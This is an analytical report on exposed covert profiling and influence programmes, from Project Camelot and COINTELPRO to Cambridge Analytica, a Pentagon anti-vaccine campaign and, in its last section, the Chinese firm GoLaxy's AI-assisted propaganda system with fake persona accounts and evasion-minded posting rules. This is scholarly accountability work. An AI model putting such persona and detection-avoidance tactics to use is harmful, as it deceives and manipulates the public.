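Much of the harm fell on people who had turned Camelot down or had nothing to do with it. The newspaper *Clarín* accused Álvaro Bunster, the University of Chile's secretary general, of opening the door to a spy, and published details of the private lives of people involved. Deputies denounced Dale Johnson, an American studying Chilean industrialists, for "Yankee espionage". Chilean scholars also became warier of visitors. "There is a new awareness," one sociologist told Diuguid. This caution made honest research harder, though it could also have hindered any later covert project in Chile.

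### Why McNamara cancelled it

The Chilean commission had no power over a project based in Washington, and it reported five months after McNamara had cancelled Camelot. Rohde argues that McNamara cancelled it because of a fight between the State and Defense Departments. On 14 June Ralph Dungan, the US ambassador in Santiago, cabled Washington to demand an explanation. The State Department then asked for the right to approve all the Pentagon's planned fieldwork abroad. The Pentagon resisted for two weeks, pointing out correctly that the research had not begun and that a State Department representative sat on Camelot's planning group.

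Someone then leaked the dispute to the American press. Rohde thinks it was almost certainly a State Department official. The *Washington Star* published the story on 27 June, and Senator Eugene McCarthy called for an inquiry. On the morning of 8 July, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin, McNamara announced that Camelot was over. (Navarro dates the cancellation to 7 July, but Rohde cites the Defense Department's press release of the 8th.) The inquiry lasted four days and did neither department much harm.

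State Department officials had worried about Camelot before the scandal. In May they learned that SORO planned to include the separatist movement in French Canada, and they privately warned the Army that this could damage relations with the Canadian government. The Army agreed to drop the study on 8 June, four days before *El Siglo*'s headline. The State Department had no authority over the rest of the project. One of its intelligence officials, Allan Evans, wrote on 15 June that the outcry in Chile gave the department a chance to act against a danger it had suspected but could not prove.

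Rohde's explanation fits the timing well. McNamara acted when Congress was about to question both departments in public, not when the Chilean papers attacked the project or when Dungan complained. Chilean anger still mattered because it gave the State Department, which already wanted the same result, a scandal to use. A sponsor without a rival department at home might have waited out the protests.

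The Pentagon also had little to lose by giving up Camelot. Semboloni and Toledo put spending by July 1965 at about $300,000, a small part of the planned budget, and the project had no data or working model. The case therefore cannot show whether the Pentagon would have abandoned a system that was already producing forecasts.

### What Congress and the State Department gained

In August 1965 the Senate cut $1.1 million from a defence spending bill because of the affair, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds* (1965). UPI put SORO's share of the defence budget at $2.7 million, so the sum was large for an office of that size. Rohde found that the cut put as many as 50 SORO jobs at risk. Congress also used its control of funding against later programmes.

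On 2 August President Johnson signed a directive that the State Department had drafted. It required the department to make sure that government-sponsored social research on foreign affairs was proper. The department set up the Foreign Affairs Research Council, which had to clear projects by military and foreign affairs agencies if they involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive activities. Grants to universities were exempt.

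The council weighed a study's value to the United States against the trouble it might cause if foreigners found out about it. It did not ask whether the study was scientifically sound or fair to the people it covered, and few of its staff had any training in social science. One official explained that clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government".

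In its first two years the council reviewed 284 studies and refused six, or about 2%. Refusals alone may understate its influence, because agencies can drop or change a proposal they expect to fail, and Pentagon officials did consult the State Department while planning their research. The council also attached extra conditions to 40% of the studies in its first year. These typically required closer coordination with American officials abroad or a higher level of classification, so a system that grew out of an exposure made some research more secret.

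American ambassadors gained more say over fieldwork in the countries where they served. In July 1965 the ambassador to Brazil, Lincoln Gordon, stopped the Brazilian part of an Army study of Communist subversion in Latin American cities, though the study continued elsewhere. The embassies in Colombia and Venezuela also objected to the study, but the State Department made them accept a visit by one researcher, who would stay inside the embassy.

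### What the Army did next

On 9 July, the day after McNamara's announcement, SORO had a new task statement titled "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". The Army wrote that Camelot's objectives were still valid but that large, comprehensive projects were no longer feasible. SORO was to divide the research into separate tasks for universities or for research organisations in the countries concerned. Each proposal was to stress its own limited objective instead of the overall goal.

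The Army also changed how SORO described its work. It told staff to avoid catchy project names and any suggestion that research might lead to American intervention, and to replace jargon with "plain 25c words". Task statements for the Army would still explain the military use of a study, while descriptions for outsiders would use language acceptable to universities, foreign governments and the State Department. SORO's researchers could no longer speak publicly about their work or contact foreign scientists without the Army's permission.

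Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, went further in a confidential directive of 18 August. It required documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal affairs to be classified and closed to foreigners. Researchers could publish work on separate tasks, but "the connection with overall task objectives should not be published". Brown also suggested using subcontractors at second or third hand for work in foreign countries. The Pentagon made concealment the rule for such work after the exposure of Camelot, an open American project that one man had misrepresented in Chile.

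Brown also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise on making such research acceptable to foreign governments and scholars. The Pentagon paid more than $40,000 for the committee's first year. When the State Department tried to write its review procedures without the Pentagon, the academy intervened on the Pentagon's side.

Other evidence also suggests that the research continued. *Project Camelot and Chile* excerpts work by the historian Ellen Herman, who describes similar SORO projects in Colombia and Peru. She reports that four years after Camelot's exposure, the Defense Department admitted that it had ended none of its social or behavioural science projects since. According to Rohde, the Pentagon had over $20 million for social research in 1965 and $27 million for foreign area research in fiscal year 1968. These categories may not match exactly, but Rohde also describes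 a steady rise in social science budgets after the brief cut.

Some claims that Camelot continued go too far. In 1974 the North American Congress on Latin America, a research group critical of US policy, wrote that Camelot had gone underground in Chile and that the CIA was using Peace Corps volunteers to carry on its work. The excerpt in *Project Camelot and Chile* gives no evidence that this was the same project, and Rohde found no sign that the CIA had any part in Camelot. Herman describes a firmer link: in 1965 the Pentagon hired Abt Associates, whose president had been a Camelot consultant, to design a computer game for monitoring internal war in Latin America. She connects it to the Chilean coup of 1973, but the contract does not show that anyone used the game to plan the coup.

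Exposure seems to have stopped the most ambitious part of Camelot, the single model, but left the project's purpose and much of the research in place. A year later the Army was still paying for research on the causes of revolt, though SORO had been renamed the Center for Research in Social Systems and several of its senior researchers had left. The work was now divided into small studies. Rohde treats this division mainly as a way to manage appearances, but it probably also weakened the science. SORO had designed the case studies and country studies to feed one model, which it would then test on one country, and separate contractors with limited objectives could not easily do that.

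Internal memos show that exposing Camelot did not end this kind of research. Newspaper readers could reasonably have concluded that it had, because by the end of 1965 they would have seen a foreign protest, a cancellation and a new review system. Camelot is easy to trace partly because it was unclassified and left papers at a university. The later studies were more classified and had no common name, so they are harder to follow, and even good archives become less informative once a programme becomes more secretive.

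### Turning point or quarrel between departments

Historians disagree about how much Camelot changed American social science. Hunt (2007), in *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research*, notes that historians have described it as particularly important. Mark Solovey argues that the scandal set off an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars began to doubt that they could separate science from politics or produce value-free knowledge. Ron Robin likewise sees it as the moment when Cold War researchers lost faith in a social science modelled on the natural sciences. Rohde disputes both accounts and thinks remarkably little changed.

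She notes that many scholars at the time were angry that McNamara had cancelled Camelot. The sociologist William Goode called it the most significant research project of the past decade and said he would gladly spend ten years on it. At a meeting of social scientists in Washington in December 1965, an audience member suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems, and the panel "demolished" him. No American professional association publicly condemned the project. Anthropologists went furthest, urging colleagues to stay out of secret intelligence work, but they did not make their code of ethics binding. Most scholars directed their anger at the State Department's new council, which they saw as a censor.

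This is strong evidence against a sudden change of heart in 1965 and 1966. It is weaker evidence against Solovey's broader claim, because ideas about objectivity can change over many years without affecting a ministry's budget. Rohde also says that Camelot revealed a divide between academic and military-funded researchers, which widened in the late 1960s. Solovey and Robin may therefore be right that the affair affected how scholars thought, even if its effects took longer to appear than "revolution" implies. Rohde has the better case on what the Army did, because she can cite its orders.

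The divide may also have made later exposures less likely. Rohde links it to the rise of private research companies that worked on foreign affairs and had few ties to universities. Hopper had invited dozens of outside scholars to give Camelot academic prestige, and one of them, Galtung, exposed it. A company that hires its own staff for classified work has much less reason to send its plans to outside scholars.

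## Official inquiries: five exposed programmes and what legislatures did

The record of Camelot comes mostly from papers that officials never expected outsiders to read. For many other programmes, the best evidence comes from official inquiries, whose staff can often demand documents, question officials under oath or seize a company's computers. Legislatures can then change the law or cut off funding.

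Five programmes exposed between 1971 and 2024 give some idea of how much covert attempts to predict or steer populations achieve. They are the FBI's disruption of American political movements, a Pentagon project to detect terrorist plots in personal records, USAID's disguised text-message network in Cuba, voter profiling by the British company Cambridge Analytica, and a US military campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Legislators considered all five, but their vote ended only the Pentagon project.

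### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret operations against American political groups under the name "counterintelligence programs", or COINTELPRO. The main evidence comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the committee's staff investigators, calls the official title a misnomer for domestic covert action. The Office of Justice Programs (1992) lists the five targets as the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the New Left, the protest movement of the 1960s.

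FBI agents tried to break up marriages, get people sacked, cut off groups' funding and provoke violence between rival gangs. They also made a sustained attempt to destroy Martin Luther King. According to the Church Committee, the FBI turned to these secret methods partly because Supreme Court rulings had limited the government's power to act openly against dissidents.

The Church Committee distinguished between collecting information, passing it on and using it to disrupt groups, but found that the three were closely related in practice. Agents could also use a file on a group's members to find where those members were vulnerable.

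On 8 March 1971, people calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI burgled the bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. None of the burglars worked for the FBI, so Grimes's leak formula, which counts only insiders, does not cover this kind of exposure. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, formally ended the programmes the following month, a decision the Church Committee linked to the threat of public exposure.

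The burglary led Hoover to close the programmes, but the Senate didn't open a full inquiry for almost four years. It created the committee on 27 January 1975, by 82 votes to 4, after Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that intelligence agencies were collecting information on the political activities of American citizens. The FBI's files were opened only after this separate scandal about the CIA.

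Those files showed that the operations were much larger than the burglars could have known from the papers they stole, which came from one small office. The Church Committee could trace five programmes over fifteen years. At its hearing on the FBI, the committee was told that the bureau's reports had supplied much of the information used in domestic operations by the Army and the CIA. FBI officers had also helped to develop the Huston plan of 1970, which proposed expanding surveillance of American citizens.

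The committee warned that domestic intelligence threatened to undermine American democracy unless Congress passed new and tighter controls. Congress did only part of this. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires agencies to get a court order for much of the electronic surveillance they do inside the United States for foreign intelligence. But Congress never passed a general law on which domestic groups the FBI may investigate. Those limits came from guidelines that Attorney General Edward Levi issued in 1976, and later attorneys general loosened them.

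It is harder to tell whether exposure stopped the disruption. Hoover's order closing the programme allowed field offices to propose similar actions case by case. The FBI eventually told the committee about two such actions from after April 1971, and the committee found a third. It couldn't tell how many more there had been, because agents would have recorded them in ordinary case files. Still, a campaign that headquarters had directed for fifteen years ended within weeks of the burglary, and nobody has shown that the FBI resumed it on the same scale. Exposure seems to have ended the organised programme without stopping every agent who had learned its methods.

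### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a prediction programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* describes how the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its researchers wanted to search credit card, medical, travel, police and other government records for signs of terrorist plots so that analysts could stop them.

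Like Camelot, TIA was an open project, but people would not have known if it searched their records. Parts of the work became secret after Congress intervened. Newspaper columnists and privacy groups warned the public about TIA in late 2002, less than a year after the office opened.

In early 2003 Congress restricted use of the technology and gave the Pentagon 90 days to report on the programme. DARPA's report, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), appeared on 20 May under the project's new name. The new name kept the old initials, and opposition to the programme continued.

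That summer the two chambers approved different restrictions on TIA. The House voted on 8 July to limit its use to data on people who were not US citizens, according to Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003). The Senate approved a complete ban on spending, which Senator Ron Wyden had proposed and the Bush administration opposed. Robert Popp, an official in Poindexter's office, told Nextgov that the Pentagon was lobbying Congress to save the programme.

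Members of Congress then learned that the same office was paying for a website where traders could bet on terrorist attacks. The prices were supposed to reveal what informed people expected, but the plan caused outrage. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reported that Wyden said the discovery gave him another incentive to keep going. On 24 September negotiators from both chambers agreed to end TIA and close the office.

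Wyden announced that "the lights are out", and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, declared "a resounding victory for individual liberty". According to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003), the researchers argued at a Pentagon advisory committee meeting on 30 September that TIA had ended early largely because DARPA had not explained the programme's uses and safeguards well enough. Poor communication may account for some of the hostility, but Congress voted against the programme after receiving DARPA's own account of it in May.

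The law was narrower than the celebrations suggested. Section 8131, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), bars the use of money from any act of Congress for TIA. But it exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which lawmakers described in a classified annex. The government could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Mark (2003), in *Congress Kills TIA Program*, pointed out that intelligence agencies could go on using technology developed under TIA. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* warned that breaking up the programme could produce many smaller versions of it.

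These warnings were at least partly right. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in the *National Journal* that two of TIA's main components had moved, under new names, to a research group based at National Security Agency headquarters. The Army had broken up Camelot in much the same way, but through internal orders, whereas Congress wrote the exception for TIA into law.

The ban did have an important effect, because Congress closed the office and ended the Pentagon's plan for a single system to search Americans' records. It did not protect foreigners, since Congress had expressly allowed agencies to use the tools on them.

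### ZunZuneo

Congress was much less troubled by ZunZuneo. It was part of a three-year programme to support civil society in Cuba, for which USAID gave the contractor Creative Associates $15.5 million in October 2008. Creative set aside $1.7 million in 12 grants for the network, which ran from June 2009 to August 2012. USAID's Office of Inspector General found that the network began when someone gave Creative 500,000 Cuban mobile phone numbers, saying they came from the island's informal market.

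The project also tried to forecast who might support change. In its proposal, Creative sorted Cubans into five categories, from committed loyalists such as the army and police to committed opponents, and planned to work with the three in between. It classed teachers as passively loyal, for example, and artists as passively disloyal. The first grantee, a Nicaraguan company called NiteMedia, sent test messages and studied the replies to try to place each person on this scale. It learned who was receptive to the messages but gathered almost nothing about anyone's political leanings.

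When the Associated Press exposed the project in April 2014, the most serious claim was that operators planned to organise "smart mobs". USAID replied that the references to smart mobs in the documents had nothing to do with Cuba or ZunZuneo, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The inspector general's reviewers did find a connection, since a consultant had described smart mobs at a session on developing the messaging idea. But Creative's project leader said that nobody had intended to use them in Cuba, and the reviewers found no sign in the final activity reports that anyone had organised one.

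The inspector general's findings on concealment were more damaging to USAID. State Department lawyers had advised in 2009 that American programmes in Cuba were not covert, partly because the government did not tell grantees to deny its support. But Mobile Accord, the Denver company that took over the network, wrote that there would be "absolutely no mention of United States government involvement". It set up a company in the Cayman Islands to own the network and pay its bills. Some project workers used aliases. One planning document proposed recruiting a chief executive who would not know that the US government had created the business.

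Senators were divided over the project. On 8 April 2014 Patrick Leahy, who chaired the subcommittee that approved USAID's budget, called it a "cockamamie" idea, and USAID's head, Rajiv Shah, said he did not "specifically know" who had thought of it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Patrick Leahy Rips Cuban Twitter 'Cockamamie Idea'* (2014). Leahy also said that USAID employees around the world had written to complain that such projects put them in danger, according to AccessWDUN, a Georgia news site. Other senators, including Robert Menendez and Marco Rubio, defended the effort to help Cubans communicate.

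Leahy also said he had not known about ZunZuneo while it was running. In March 2012, however, USAID had replied to a letter from him and two other senators that its Cuban programmes had improved communication through mobile phone messages and the internet. The reply did not name the network, and a senator could have read it without learning that the agency was running a disguised company. USAID had kept such poor records of its contacts with Congress that the reviewers could not establish everything members had been told.

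The inspector general made 16 recommendations in December 2015, and USAID accepted them all. They covered contract waivers, conflicts of interest, legal responsibilities and record-keeping. One was that USAID consider screening its partners to protect programmes from hostile intelligence services. The recommendations would make a future ZunZuneo better managed and perhaps harder to discover, but none required the agency to tell users who was paying for a service.

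The American budget for democracy work in Cuba barely changed after the Associated Press exposed ZunZuneo in April 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Cuba* (2016) puts spending at $19.3 million in fiscal 2013 and $20 million in each of the next three years. In June 2014 a Senate committee proposed cutting this to $10 million, with another $5 million for private businesses, but Congress did not adopt the cut. Congress had barred USAID from starting new Cuban projects with the 2014 money, but it passed that ban in January, three months before the Associated Press story, so the ban was not a response to the story. By October 2015 USAID was planning to spend $6.25 million in Cuba on humanitarian and human rights work.

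Exposure therefore placed no binding limit on this kind of work. It came too late to stop ZunZuneo, and Congress kept funding other projects with the same goal. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 as part of a general attack on foreign aid, not because of anything the inquiry found.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a British group of companies that advised political campaigns. It claimed to predict voters' personalities and choose advertisements to suit them. The most detailed evidence on its methods is a letter to Parliament from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. According to the ICO (2020), SCL built its voter profiles as follows:

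1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app with a personality quiz, which about 300,000 people used.
2. The app collected those users' data and that of their Facebook friends, unless the friends had blocked such sharing. Facebook put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.
3. Kogan used the quiz results to model how the pages people "liked" related to their personalities, then estimated the personalities of the friends.
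4. His company matched about 30 million of these people to American voter records by name, date of birth and location, and sold the results to SCL under a contract signed in June 2014.
5. SCL added commercial data, calculated further scores, such as how likely each person was to be a Republican, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertising.

The press exposed Cambridge Analytica twice. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological data on Facebook users. The report drew little public attention. Facebook asked SCL to delete the data, and SCL staff searched their servers for it in early 2016. SCL's director, Alexander Nix, certified in April 2017 that the company had deleted everything. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, took documents to *The Observer* and *The New York Times*. By then Donald Trump,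 another client, was president. Cambridge Analytica closed within two months.

Wylie told *The Observer* that the company had built models to target people's "inner demons". Many reports treated its power to predict and persuade as established, and the company had encouraged this. It claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, more than a trillion in all. The datasets the ICO listed for September 2015 total about 400 billion data points, most of them ordinary consumer data from a single supplier. The ICO did not have a complete list, but it concluded that the claim may have been an exaggeration.

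The ICO had far better evidence than the reporters. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct what SCL's analysts had done. The analysts had mostly used free, widely available software and compared standard models to see which predicted best. The ICO found no sign that SCL had technology other data analysts lacked.

The models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. A model can learn patterns in the data used to build it that don't hold for other people. Internal messages showed that some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were telling the public.

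ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* went further than the regulator had. The ICO gave no measured accuracy for new voters, and it did not test whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. It could not establish whether campaigns had used particular parts of Kogan's data. Some devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The ICO's letter is strong evidence that the company oversold its methods, but experiments on tailored messages are needed to judge how much effect those methods had.

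The company's role in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union also turned out to be smaller than many people believed. The data that Kogan sold to SCL covered American voters, so the ICO concluded that nobody could have used it in the referendum. SCL did limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, a pro-Brexit party. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that Brexit supporters were using the ICO's letter to suggest that there had been no wrongdoing. It argued that the letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never claimed the connection it ruled out. The complaint about scope is fair, since the ICO had fined two pro-Brexit campaigns. But City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* shows that the accusation was widespread.

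Investigators' powers stopped at national borders. In August 2020 the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, later told MPs that the committee had never asked her office for them, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The largest penalties fell on Facebook. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine in July 2019 because Facebook had broken an earlier promise to the commission about users' privacy. The fine was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000. SCL paid only an £18,000 fine, for failing to comply with an ICO order, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies.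 In February 2019, a committee of MPs that had investigated the affair called for an independent regulator of social media. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors of Facebook's parent company settled a lawsuit in which shareholders wanted them to repay the costs of the scandal.

Wylie's disclosures drove away Cambridge Analytica's clients, who did not want to be associated with it. The company closed within a year, before any fines were imposed. The ICO found that SCL had drawn up plans to move its data abroad but closed before it could carry them out.

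The methods survived more easily. Anyone can download the software, and the commercial data is still on sale. Several former employees soon joined Data Propria, an American company that also did political data work. Kogan's route to the Facebook data closed because of a policy change that predated the scandal. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose most of their access to friends' data, but existing apps such as Kogan's had about a year before the change applied to them. SCL signed its contract with his company during that period.

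### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic the US military used false social media accounts to persuade Filipinos to distrust medical aid from China. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (June 2024) identified at least 300 Twitter accounts that posed as Filipinos, almost all created in the summer of 2020. The posts attacked Chinese face masks and test kits, as well as the Sinovac vaccine, which was the first available in the Philippines. Their Tagalog slogan meant "China is the virus". The campaign also reached Central Asia, the Middle East and other parts of Southeast Asia.

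According to Reuters' *Special Report*, the military was retaliating for Chinese efforts to blame the United States for the pandemic. It was trying to steer opinion about China, but its messages could also discourage people from taking the only vaccine they could get.

The campaign ended in 2021, three years before the public learned of it. Reuters reported that Facebook staff had recognised the military's false accounts and complained privately to the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. After Joe Biden became president, the White House told the military to stop its anti-vaccine messages.

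After the Reuters story, the Philippine health department asked for an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024). Within a week, Senator Imee Marcos, who chaired the foreign relations committee, and Representative France Castro had filed resolutions calling for inquiries, according to Interaksyon's *Lawmakers push for probe into Pentagon’s anti-vax propaganda operation*.

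The Senate committee had little power to obtain evidence about a foreign army. A foreign ministry official told the committee that Washington had not yet given a formal answer, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation*. Some witnesses Marcos had invited did not attend, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024).

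The Pentagon replied to the Philippine government in a document dated 25 June, conceding that it had "made some missteps" and that the campaign was "misaligned with our priorities", according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Neither government published the document. Filipinos learned of it in July from a podcast by Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, and Reuters then obtained access to it, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The Philippine government was expanding its military cooperation with the United States at the time, which may have made it reluctant to pursue the matter in public.

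In the same document, the Pentagon said it had "vastly improved oversight and accountability" of its information operations since 2022. Outsiders cannot check this, and the Reuters story cannot have caused any improvements that began two years before it was published. Nobody announced a penalty. Reuters also found that in February 2024 General Dynamics IT, a contractor that had worked on the campaign, won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services to the military. The officials who ended the anti-vaccine messages seem to have objected to their subject, not to the use of false accounts.

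### Where the press and the inquiries differed

Whether the press understated or overstated a programme depended on who supplied the evidence. The Media burglars had only a fragment of the FBI's records, so the first stories understated COINTELPRO. Reporters on Cambridge Analytica relied partly on a former employee and on the company's own advertising, both of which made its methods sound more powerful than they probably were. The Associated Press worked from ZunZuneo's planning documents, which included ideas that nobody carried out.

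The Philippine case is different because the inquiry added little. Reuters had spoken to former American officials and matched their descriptions to real accounts, and the Pentagon then confirmed the main claim. Without those officials, Marcos's committee would have had no one to tell it who ran the accounts.

Sponsors and their critics can both have reasons to exaggerate a programme's power, so an inquiry is especially useful for judging how well it worked. Only someone who can read the internal messages is likely to discover that the staff had doubts.

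### Which reactions were binding

What happened to each programme depended more on who controlled its money or legal authority than on how angry the public was. Congress objected to TIA's use of Americans' records but not to foreign intelligence, so it wrote a law that stopped the first and funded the second. Many members agreed with ZunZuneo's purpose, so they criticised USAID's methods but renewed the budget. Cambridge Analytica depended on clients who could hire someone else. These cases fit Rohde's account of why McNamara cancelled Camelot.

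The nationality of the targets also made a difference. COINTELPRO and TIA, the two government programmes that led to new American laws, threatened Americans, while the two that targeted Cubans and Filipinos led only to hearings, recommendations and a private admission. We would expect this if legislators respond mainly to people who can vote for them. Filipinos could turn to their own Senate, but it could neither compel the Pentagon to testify nor cut its budget.

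Facebook's restrictions on apps and the White House's order to the military both took effect before the related scandals broke. Neither depended on public anger, because Facebook could close off the data on its own and the White House could give the military orders. Such decisions are easy to overlook because inquiries usually start with a scandal and examine what followed.

Five cases are too few to show how often exposure restrains a programme, and all the sponsors were American or British. Legislatures, courts and newspapers in the US and Britain are freer to investigate than those in many other countries, so exposure may restrain programmes elsewhere even less.

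| Programme and aim | When it ran | Who exposed it | Official reaction | Law or penalty | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO: disrupt American political movements | 1956–1971 | Burglars at Media, Pennsylvania, 1971 | Church Committee inquiry, 1975–1976 | Attorney general's guidelines, 1976; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | At least three similar actions after the formal end |
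| Total Information Awareness: detect terrorist plots in personal records | 2002–2003 | Press and privacy groups, using public information, 2002 | Congress demanded a report, then voted to end the programme | Spending ban, 2003, with a classified exception | Tools for foreign intelligence, reportedly at an NSA-based research group |
| ZunZuneo: build a disguised network to encourage political change in Cuba | 2009–2012 | Associated Press, 2014 | Congressional hearings; inspector general's review, 2015 | 16 recommendations; no new law or penalty | About $20 million a year for democracy work in Cuba |
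| Cambridge Analytica: profile voters and target advertising | 2014–2018 | *The Guardian*, 2015; Christopher Wylie and the press, 2018 | Inquiries by the ICO, British MPs and the Federal Trade Commission | Facebook: $5 billion and £500,000; SCL: £18,000; Nix: seven-year ban as a director | The software, the commercial data and some of the staff, at other companies |
| Pentagon vaccine campaign: turn Filipinos and others against Chinese medical aid | 2020–2021 | Reuters, 2024 | Philippine Senate hearing; private US admission | None announced | The military's secret influence work, with a new $493 million contract |

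## Leaked company files: AI systems for profiling and influence

Outsiders have learned about the AI systems that companies in Beijing and Moscow build largely from files that insiders leaked or hackers stole. Foreign investigators cannot seize these companies' computers the way British authorities seized Cambridge Analytica's. Leaks published in 2025 and 2026 exposed GoLaxy, a Chinese data company; the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that runs propaganda campaigns; and PAUK, a media-monitoring tool meant for Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

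Company files mix finished work with hopes and advertising, so it helps to sort each claim by how far the work had got. A system is planned if someone proposed or ordered it, built if it existed and ran, used if operators applied it to real people, and effective if it changed what those people thought or did. A genuine proposal proves only that someone planned the system.

News reports can easily present a plan as something already done. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy planned to generate at least 100 virtual characters to talk with people in Mandarin, Hoklo and English, but Taipei Times (2026) reported that the company had created them. Both summarised the same documents, which Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, had analysed.

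### GoLaxy's Smart Propaganda System

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, a link to a collection of Chinese documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to study them. The 399 pages were internal papers from GoLaxy, which grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and Benson explained in *The GoLaxy Documents* that Vanderbilt put the papers online so that journalists, officials and the public could examine the evidence.

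The most important papers concern the Smart Propaganda System, which GoLaxy also called GoPro. Two scripts for presentations to leaders of the academy describe its four functions: monitoring, target selection, text generation and delivery. The speakers refer to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, so the scripts probably date from before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

GoLaxy claimed to collect political, military and economic material from 8 million sources in places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Its software grouped this material into daily events and estimated where each news outlet and prominent account stood on them. To select targets, it looked for the people and organisations behind an event and profiled their habits, political leanings and opinions.

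GoLaxy's text generation was more modest than some later accounts suggest. Its tools could continue a passage, recommend source material, reword a text in several ways, and draft long articles. The company presented them mainly as help for human writers. The scripts predate DeepSeek, the Chinese language model that The Record describes as powering the personas. The New York Times links DeepSeek only to GoLaxy's public platform.

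GoLaxy's system relied on accounts with invented identities to deliver its content. The company claimed to have built up hundreds of humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, which staff could direct from one control panel. A slide presentation in the archive explains how to match an account's behaviour to an invented person's nationality, language, time zone, interests and politics.

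A page of working rules dated 23 November 2020 is better evidence that the tool existed, because a team has little reason to write such rules unless it is running a system or about to start. Several accounts could post the same message, but one account could not repeat it within four hours. After posting, an account had to wait at least five minutes before doing anything else. It also had to space out likes and follows by hours, partly because the team had too few internet addresses.

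### The numbers for Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States

In one script, GoLaxy told the academy's leaders that it had monitored 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found more than 3,000 people and 100 opinion leaders involved with the national security law. In the other, it said it had searched 9.66 million Twitter users as well as the 180,000 in Hong Kong, but it gave the same totals of people and opinion leaders for two events, the law and a planned visit to Taiwan by the American politician Mike Pompeo. The speakers were evidently using the numbers loosely.

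Staff were more careful in an internal progress note, where they counted more than 170,000 accounts as "possibly" from Hong Kong because they had inferred where the users lived. The team wanted to profile 200,000 of the city's roughly 750,000 Twitter users by sex, age, occupation, location and education. It had gathered data on 32 million Twitter accounts and 45 million accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The note includes directions for opening the database on the internal network, so GoLaxy had probably built it.

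For Taiwan, Doublethink Lab found 170 detailed files on politicians, data on 75 parties and nearly 24,000 civic groups, and about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, or about one for every resident. GoLaxy also planned to collect 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group.

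The archive includes a finished report on Taiwan's online debate for the week ending 1 December 2023, six weeks before a presidential election. Using its monitoring tools, GoLaxy counted 634,448 items that week, of which 94,791 were articles or posts and the rest were reactions such as likes, shares and page views. Its analysts expected the third-placed candidate, Ko Wen-je, to lose ground and the race to come down to the ruling Democratic Progressive Party and the opposition Kuomintang. One of their four recommendations was to mobilise a "net army", meaning organised online commenters, against claims that the Kuomintang was selling out Taiwan. The report does not show whether anyone took the advice.

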